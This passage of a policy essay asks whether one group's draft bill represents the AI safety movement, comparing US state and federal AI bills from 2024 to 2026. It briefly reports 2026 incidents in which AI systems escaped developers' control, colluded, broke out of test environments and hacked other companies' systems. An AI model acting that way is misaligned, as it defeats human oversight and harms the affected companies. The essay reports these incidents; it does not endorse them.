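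Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that critics accused of speeding up AI. In 2025 he argued that slowing AI had become almost sacred to many effective altruists. As partial evidence, he said a prominent member of the community had publicly called him a traitor for starting the company. Other effective altruists replied that his accuser did not speak for them. Some called her campaign for a pause a fringe position, while others pointed to her long involvement in the movement. Barnett's argument therefore had the same problem as Chilson's, because it used one person's words to represent a whole community.

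Denkenberger's poll supports Barnett better than the insult does. Barnett voted for no regulation and no subsidy, and commented that nobody who had voted so far was more favourable to acceleration. By the end, only about two of the 39 voters were more favourable to it than Barnett. But people can oppose acceleration without supporting CAIP's bill, and most voters in a companion poll thought it acceptable to work at an AI lab in some role.

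Around the time CAIP announced RAAIA, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) conducted a larger survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Their question on slowing AI combined a pause with a dramatic slowdown, so a "yes" could come from someone who wanted only the slowdown. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher with larger samples criticized the sample in a companion survey of effective altruists and disputed its finding that they rated AI risk below global health and animal welfare. In the larger samples, AI risk came close to global poverty overall, and the most engaged members prioritized causes concerned with the long-term future. Results therefore depend heavily on whether a survey reaches the movement's most engaged members or its less engaged ones.

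The polls suggest that many individual members wanted measures at least as strong as CAIP's, although the polls date from more than a year after RAAIA. The movement's organisations and donors look more cautious about such measures. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, divided the community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race at all. He wrote that the first camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while the second tends to prefer binding standards like those for medicines. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post said that most of effective altruism's money and influence was in the first camp. Another replied with Denkenberger's results. Both could be right if the people with the money wanted less strict measures than the people who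 voted in the polls.

Several readers rejected Tegmark's division of people into two camps. One said people should seek global coordination while also preparing for companies to race anyway, and objected that Tegmark had ignored this position. An OpenAI employee favoured thoughtful regulation but opposed a ban on superintelligence because he thought it would drive development into secrecy. Neither view fits easily into either camp, and a single draft law would represent them even less well.

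### Why the author of a sweeping bill is not typical

Even without surveys, CAIP's decision to draft a federal statute would be a reason to doubt that it was a typical AI safety group. The groups most likely to write a complete law are those that want a large change for which no bill exists. A group that prefers voluntary standards doesn't need a statute, and one that wants a modest change can support a bill already introduced in Congress.

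Suppose a movement has 100 groups, of which 10 want permits for frontier AI, 50 want lighter compulsory rules and 40 want voluntary standards. Three of the groups that want permits publish a full bill, as do two of those that want lighter rules, and the rest publish none. Someone who read only the bills would think that 60 per cent of the groups wanted permits, when only 10 per cent do. Critics and journalists narrow the sample further if they quote only the harshest bill.

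Selection can also make a movement look less strict than it is. A group like MIRI, which thinks only a worldwide halt would be enough, has little reason to spend a year drafting permit rules for American companies, so the strictest groups may be missing from a collection of federal bills too. Selection is a reason not to treat CAIP as a random member of the movement, but it doesn't show whether CAIP was stricter or more lenient than average.

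### The pairing with California's SB 1047

Chilson relied on SB 1047 as well as CAIP's draft. Using both could strengthen his argument, because a feature shared by two separately written bills is better evidence of a common aim than a feature found in only one.

Different people wrote the two bills. CAIP's staff wrote RAAIA. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, and its sponsors included Encode Justice, Economic Security Project Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to write it. Chilson named only CAIS among the sponsors. CAIS and CAIP were separate organisations, though two of CAIP's staff had previously worked for CAIS or done research for it.

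Wiener had his own reasons for acting. Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047* quotes him as saying he would welcome a strong federal law but was not counting on one. As an elected official, he could accept or reject whatever the sponsors suggested.

| | RAAIA | SB 1047 in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | CAIP's staff | Senator Wiener, with CAIS and other sponsors |
| Progress | No sponsor in Congress | Through the state Senate |
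| Computing threshold | 10<sup>24</sup> operations, for registration and testing | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or similar ability |
| Check before release | Permits from officials for high-concern systems | The developer's own safety assessment, with paperwork for a new state office |
| Power to stop a model | Officials could order a general moratorium | Developers needed a way to shut down their own models |

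SB 1047's threshold was 100 times as high as RAAIA's. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* describes SB 1047's threshold as a bit above any model then in existence. At the chip prices assumed earlier, training a model up to the threshold would cost about $140 million under SB 1047, which few companies could have afforded, and $1.4 million under RAAIA.

Chilson made SB 1047 sound more like RAAIA than it was when he wrote that the new state office could block an AI research proposal it disliked. The bill didn't require developers to get permits from the office. They would have had to certify that they were following the rules, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they weren't. Chilson had a better point about the word "reasonable", which he counted more than 30 times in the bill. It left developers unsure what officials would expect of them.

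Both bills applied to the most capable models, used computing power to identify them, created a government office and required safety work before anything had gone wrong. People from overlapping networks wrote them, so the two texts were not fully independent. Still, Chilson could fairly conclude that more than one part of the movement wanted binding rules for the largest AI developers. The two bills don't support the same conclusion about four kinds of permit, a register of chips or prison terms of up to 25 years for defying the regulator, because those appeared only in CAIP's bill.

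Sympathisers also saw SB 1047 as a mild bill. On Denkenberger's scale it is only two steps from neutral, well before any pause. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said he had started out sceptical of it and then recommended Mowshowitz's conclusion that it was "a pretty good bill". A year later, he was among the people who declined to fund CAIP. His reasons may have had nothing to do with its proposals, but his example shows that someone can support one bill without supporting the group that wrote the other.

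From the New World also linked SB 1047 to CAIS and warned that the bill would hand power to "unelected decels", meaning officials who want to slow technology down. Opponents had good reason to ask who would staff the new office. But a sponsor's name is only indirect evidence of what a bill would do, and by mid-2024 anyone could read the bill.

### ALEC's right-to-compute model

Advocates of AI safety could use the same kind of inference against their opponents. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* would let a state restrict lawful computing only for a compelling interest. That standard is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law. The model bill explicitly covers permits, so a state that enacted it would have to meet the standard before requiring licenses for frontier AI.

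The model legislation lists four examples of a compelling interest: risk management for critical infrastructure that AI controls, fraud, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances such as noise from data centres. Catastrophic harm from a frontier model is not among them, although the list is not exhaustive and the preamble refers to industry leaders' fears about public safety. A hostile reader could take the omission as proof that opponents of AI regulation don't care about disasters.

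ALEC has authority over its own model, but not over everyone who opposes AI regulation. The evidence of endorsement is much stronger than for RAAIA. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* backs a bill based on the model and says ALEC chose the model as one of its Essential Policy Solutions for 2026. The model was also one of seven proposals in ALEC's AI toolkit, released that March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) supports a right-to-compute act and refers readers to ALEC's model and Montana's law.

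Legislators have also taken up the idea, but nothing comparable happened with RAAIA. Montana enacted a right-to-compute law in April 2025, and Barkley and Chinault list bills in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire, along with a failed constitutional amendment in New Hampshire. State think tanks promoted or testified for several of these measures.

It is less clear that these states were copying ALEC. The preamble to Montana's *SB 212* (2025) matches the opening of ALEC's model word for word, but ALEC adopted its model in the same year. ALEC's text also ends with a "codification instruction", a standard feature of Montana bills, which suggests that ALEC adapted its model from Montana's law. An important difference is that Montana's law requires a risk management policy wherever AI controls critical infrastructure, while ALEC's model only lists the policy among the things a state may have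 a compelling interest in. A critic who read only ALEC's model would miss this safety requirement, which is part of the movement's main success.

The model law is also less sweeping than it looks. It doesn't change federal law, so it would not block a federal permit system like CAIP's. A later state legislature could repeal it or add an exception, as with any ordinary statute. Barkley and Chinault also note that existing laws against fraud and other harms would still apply to people who use AI.

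ALEC's model represents the opponents of AI regulation better than RAAIA represents the AI safety movement, because more organisations have publicly adopted it and one state has enacted a version. Even so, it would be unfair to attribute all the model's omissions to each of its supporters. Barkley and Chinault, Chilson's colleagues at the Abundance Institute, cite SB 1047 as the kind of proposal that a right to compute should guard against. That is good evidence that they oppose such bills, but it doesn't show that Chilson is indifferent to AI disasters, just as a donation to CAIP in 2024 doesn't show that the donor wanted prison terms for AI developers.

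## What AI safety groups supported from 2024 to 2026

The critics' third premise is that CAIP's draft expressed a settled goal, which its supporters would keep pursuing after defeats and changes of circumstance. Other AI safety groups are a better test of this than CAIP, which by May 2025 was weeks from running out of money. From 2024 to 2026, these groups could respond to bills that had sponsors, and two of those bills became law.

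### Which parts of RAAIA came back

Five features made RAAIA unusually strict: government approval before a company trained or released a model, emergency power to halt development, tracking of hardware, criminal penalties, and expanded liability. The table shows which later proposals shared them. A dash means published descriptions of the proposal don't mention the feature.

| Proposal | Government approval before training or release | Emergency power to halt | Hardware tracking | Criminal penalties | Expanded liability |
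|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | No; developers assessed their own models | No; developers had to be able to shut down their own models | Large computing clusters had to check customers' identities | None in the final text | The state attorney general could sue |
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York), 2025 | No | No | No | No; fines only | No |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft (June 2026) | No | — | — | Fines for breaking the safety rules | — |
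| FRONTIER Act (July 2026, later revised) | No, but the revised version lets officials block dangerous models | Yes | — | Fines | — |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Yes, after a pause | A pause and a permanent ban | Export controls only | Up to 20 years in prison | — |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Yes, a licence before release | Officials could block dangerous models | — | — | — |
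| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (December 2026) | Government tests before deployment, with power to block release | Yes | — | Civil penalties | Yes, for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Under a licensing system, a company must wait for an official's approval, while a power to block lets it go ahead unless an official stops it. RAAIA would have required licences for high-concern systems, and among the later proposals only the ban and the MONITOR Act clearly do the same.

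Government control over releases disappeared from the main bills in 2025 and came back in 2026, but prison terms came back only in the ban. Chip tracking, which CAIP kept in both of its drafts, has not come back in these bills, although some senators once wanted something similar. S. 5616, a Senate bill that expired in January 2025, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power, according to the text published by Congress.

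### Disclosure laws after the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and its supporters then backed a milder bill, SB 53. Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, co-sponsored SB 53 with another safety group, the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act later that year.

Both laws rely on disclosure, and neither lets an official refuse permission for a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out their main rules. Large developers must publish an explanation of how they manage catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Fines run up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

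A company can comply with California's requirements without revealing much. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which met them with a "barebones framework" describing its safety practices in general terms. Bullock, who works at the research institute LawAI and calls himself "an AI safety guy", still thought California's light touch was "a good thing".

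The groups that sponsored SB 53 were willing to support a weaker law than the one they had asked for. Their support does not show whether they thought SB 53 was enough. An observer has to judge that from what they asked for after it passed.

### A federal bill without permits

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Its safety rules borrowed heavily from the states, and Bullock found that some transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53.

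The main addition was a system of licensed auditors, though the draft did not require licences for the models themselves. Large developers would have to let an independent verification organisation check every six months whether they were following the rules and taking adequate precautions. A company that refused to hire an auditor could face heavy fines. But Bullock found it unclear what would happen if the auditor judged the precautions inadequate.

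The main complaint about the draft was that, for three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. A group whose settled goal was government permits might instead have attacked the draft for leaving them out. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake", according to Mollenkamp in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. His group had already launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but he also opposed overriding the states and said the draft fell short of what was necessary to keep Americans safe.

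Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far, but that Congress should not pass it as written. He expected an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community to support it or stay neutral if it clearly overrode only the three states' frontier safety laws and replaced them with federal versions of the same rules. If this informed guess was right, most groups in the summer of 2026 would have accepted a law that required audits and disclosure but not permits.

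#### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan and other members of both parties. It kept the audits and overrode fewer state laws.

Besides lacking RAAIA's permits, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs in how its rules can be changed and how systems are assessed. RAAIA made rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen. The FRONTIER Act would let the official in charge raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, exempting some companies, but that clause gives no power to lower them. RAAIA would have had officials ask whether the most dangerous systems came with mathematical proof of safety, while the FRONTIER Act would have auditors ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

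The strictest assessments would apply only to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could therefore bring a fine of up to $365 million, a serious sum even for such a company, but no one would face prison. The bill also provided for emergency orders.

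Safety groups liked the bill much better than the June draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "very much a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Bullock thought it was "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". These comments come from Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection her office put together to promote the bill, so they don't show how many groups disliked it.

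People can also praise a bill at this stage to help improve it. Representative Scott Peters said he backed the June draft "so we could develop a better bill", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. A safety group could have welcomed the July version for the same reason.

### What groups demanded after the incidents

During the summer, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their systems had escaped human control. On 16 September, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders about what any federal AI law should contain, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI, the Secure AI Project and the Alliance for Secure AI, and consumer and good-government groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. Malo Bourgon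 of MIRI signed as an individual.

The groups asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They called these "the minimum threshold" for a federal law.

This went further than SB 53, under which companies write their own safety plans. It also went further than the law that Bullock, two months earlier, had expected most groups to accept. All three SB 1047 sponsors named earlier signed the letter, although that bill had let developers assess their own models. So the same organisations asked for more government control in 2026 than in 2024.

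But the letter did not ask for licences, a register of chips or prison terms. A government can enforce a binding standard by punishing companies that break it, without approving each model in advance, as it does with many consumer products. The movement did not unite behind most of the details of RAAIA's programme when it had the chance.

Bourgon signed the letter although its demand is much weaker than the worldwide halt that MIRI seeks, presumably as a step toward that halt. Most of the other signatories have not publicly stated a stronger goal to compare the letter with.

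#### Anthropic's leaked draft

A month later, in October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. This gave the groups a chance to reject a weaker proposal. Like RAAIA, it was a model bill, but a company had written it and had not meant the public to see it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic’s bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop, and feared it would prevent a stronger law later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that many safety advocates criticised the bill and that Anthropic said within days it would revise the text.

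The advocates' reaction shows there was a limit to what they would accept as a step forward. They had welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which lacked licences, because it improved on existing law, but they attacked Anthropic's draft because they thought it might close off better options.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

The proposal closest to what RAAIA's critics feared came from two progressive politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September.

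The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. A board of experts would advise the department. Its staff would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

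People who broke or tried to evade the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. RAAIA had a maximum prison sentence five years longer, but would have let companies with permits keep building more powerful systems.

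The ban may cover more than its name implies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include artificial general intelligence and, depending on how officials interpreted "a broad range", might include some existing models. The Associated Press described the definition more narrowly, as covering systems that *exceed* human ability, so the ban's scope depends heavily on the exact wording of the statute.

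Sanders defended the bill by citing the companies' promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta had since made similar commitments. He argued that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments.

#### Who endorsed it

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill under their own names. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that people should not take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, expected the current path to end in an existential catastrophe. He said he was not speaking for his employer.

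These endorsements are good evidence that some people in the industry wanted a ban enough to risk annoying their employers, but they don't show how many colleagues agreed. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor their summary lists an AI safety organisation in support, though a group could favour a ban without appearing in either.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress and had some features of a message bill. Sanders also had his own reasons for proposing it. In June he had introduced legislation for a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and he describes their owners as oligarchs. Critics who treat the ban as the AI safety movement's real programme would have to explain why it came from politicians who had opposed big business long before they proposed it.

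### The December bills and Amodei's outline

By early December, there were three bills that would let the government block dangerous models without banning superintelligence outright. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

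Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest. It contains no binding federal safety standards, so it seems to fall short of the first demand in the September letter. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improved, and require people to oversee the work. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once, but most other rules would not take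 effect for 18 months.

RAAIA had no close equivalent to the limits on the pace of improvement. Those limits respond to a newer worry, that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building their successors. The emphasis on internal use also fits the incidents of 2026, many of which involved models that companies were testing or using themselves.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

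Amodei had asked for far less in 2025, when he wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for managing risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By November 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was asking for government control over training, a demand CAIP seems to have dropped in its second draft.

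The leaked bill makes Amodei's change harder to interpret. A critic who read it in October as a statement of what Anthropic wanted would have concluded that the company opposed strong regulation. A month later Amodei, its chief executive, published a much stricter plan. The bill may have contained only what Anthropic thought Congress would pass, or the backlash may have changed the company's position.

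The table records what safety groups and people who work for them said about each proposal.

| Proposal | Support | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The political arm of CAIS, Encode and Economic Security Project Action sponsored it | MIRI's president thought it too mild |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53; signatories of the 2026 letter wanted to keep "strong state laws" | Bullock thought SB 53 allowed empty disclosures |
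| Great American AI Act | Bullock and the Alliance for Secure AI praised parts of it | Both objected to its override of state laws, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Encode, AVERI, Secure AI Now and Bullock welcomed it | Encode, AVERI and Bullock wanted changes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI company employees, as individuals; the sponsors' announcement lists no organisation | — |
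| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Too new for a clear record; Beyer said the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were consulting "safety leaders" | — |

The September letter didn't name any bill, so it doesn't show whether groups such as the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI supported any of these texts.

### Why approval powers returned

One explanation is that advocates wanted government control over dangerous models all along and asked for less while they had to. Another is that the incidents and stronger models of 2026 changed people's minds, including those of people who had never belonged to the movement.

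| | If advocates held the goal throughout | If events changed minds |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They ask for more as soon as Congress will listen, for whatever reason | They ask for more after the events, and because of them |
| Who moves | Politicians move towards a position that advocates already held | Advocates, companies and politicians all move |
| Weaker laws | Advocates accept them as steps and keep asking for more | Advocates regard them as sufficient until the events |

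#### Timing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. The June discussion draft still gave officials no clear power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, included emergency orders. Two other members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says the bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies. By September, Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models.

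This sequence fits the idea that events changed advocates' minds, but it is only weak evidence against the idea that some had been waiting since 2024 for a chance to speak. The incidents gave everyone new evidence of danger and also made Congress more willing to listen, so both kinds of advocate would have spoken up at the same time. Green-Lowe had told donors in 2025 that he expected a disaster to create the next opportunity for CAIP's proposals.

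If that opportunity had worked out as he hoped, Congress might have used CAIP's text. Instead, Obernolte and Trahan built on SB 53, the milder law that two states had already tried in some form. The wording that spread from the safety groups' earlier work was wording they had accepted as a compromise.

#### Who moved

The biggest change was in the White House. According to Bullock, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. After Mythos, it set up voluntary testing of new models, and senior officials considered mandatory licensing. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock called this "a de facto licensing regime". Hashim and colleagues later described the MONITOR Act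 as in effect a formal version of the administration's approach.

The Trump administration clearly did not share the AI safety movement's goals. It remained sceptical of broader rules, and in September the president was still resisting calls for more oversight. But officials who had opposed regulation ended up controlling the release of a model once they thought it was dangerous.

Members of Congress gave similar reasons for acting. Trahan said Mythos had moved her to support a federal bill. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and that the technology was advancing much faster than people had assumed. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline in November, Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies'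 systems" (Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Politicians like to present their bills as a response to the news, so these statements overstate how much the events of 2026 mattered. Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat "for years", and the sponsors of S. 5616 had proposed federal oversight of frontier models before any of these incidents. Still, the number of newcomers is hard to explain by a change in the political climate alone. The SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor from Utah, and the Kill Switch Act had one from Texas.

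#### Whether weaker laws were enough

The safety groups' conduct supports the first explanation better than the politicians' does. The groups accepted SB 53 and asked Congress for more within a year. If they had inflated their original demand and already got what they really wanted, they would have had no reason to ask for more, unless something had since changed their minds. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now said in July 2026 that in an ideal world, federal standards for models before deployment would have passed "a year ago", which was before Mythos and the summer's incidents. He was speaking with hindsight, but he evidently did not think the state laws had been sufficient.

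In arguing for a federal bill, Bullock said it was worth creating an agency with expertise and legal powers even if officials made little use of them at first, because they might need to act quickly later. Green-Lowe had defended CAIP's chip reports on similar grounds. People who argue this way support a mild law partly because it makes a stricter one easier. Opponents of such laws often suspect this motive, which Bullock stated publicly along with his reason for it.

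Other evidence suggests that many advocates' aims did change. Bullock liked SB 53's light touch for its own sake. In July he expected most groups to accept a law without permits, but in September twenty organisations set a higher minimum in a letter that opened by citing the incidents and whistleblowers. They may have been using the news to justify an old demand, but it seems at least as likely that watching AI systems escape their developers' control made some of them want stricter rules than before.

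Both explanations are therefore partly right, because each fits different people. CAIP and MIRI openly wanted strong government powers before 2026. Many officials, legislators and at least one AI company's chief executive came to want them later. Most safety groups probably fall in between, since they always wanted binding rules for the largest developers but came to want stricter ones.

The third premise holds for a broad aim that RAAIA shared with much of the movement, which was to keep AI companies from having the final say over the safety of their most dangerous models. It fails for prison terms and chip tracking, which the groups' joint letter left out when Congress was most willing to listen. Licensing is a harder case because people outside the movement did so much to bring it back in 2026. The MONITOR Act isn't proof of what advocates secretly wanted in 2024, because the Trump administration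 had already begun to control releases for its own reasons.
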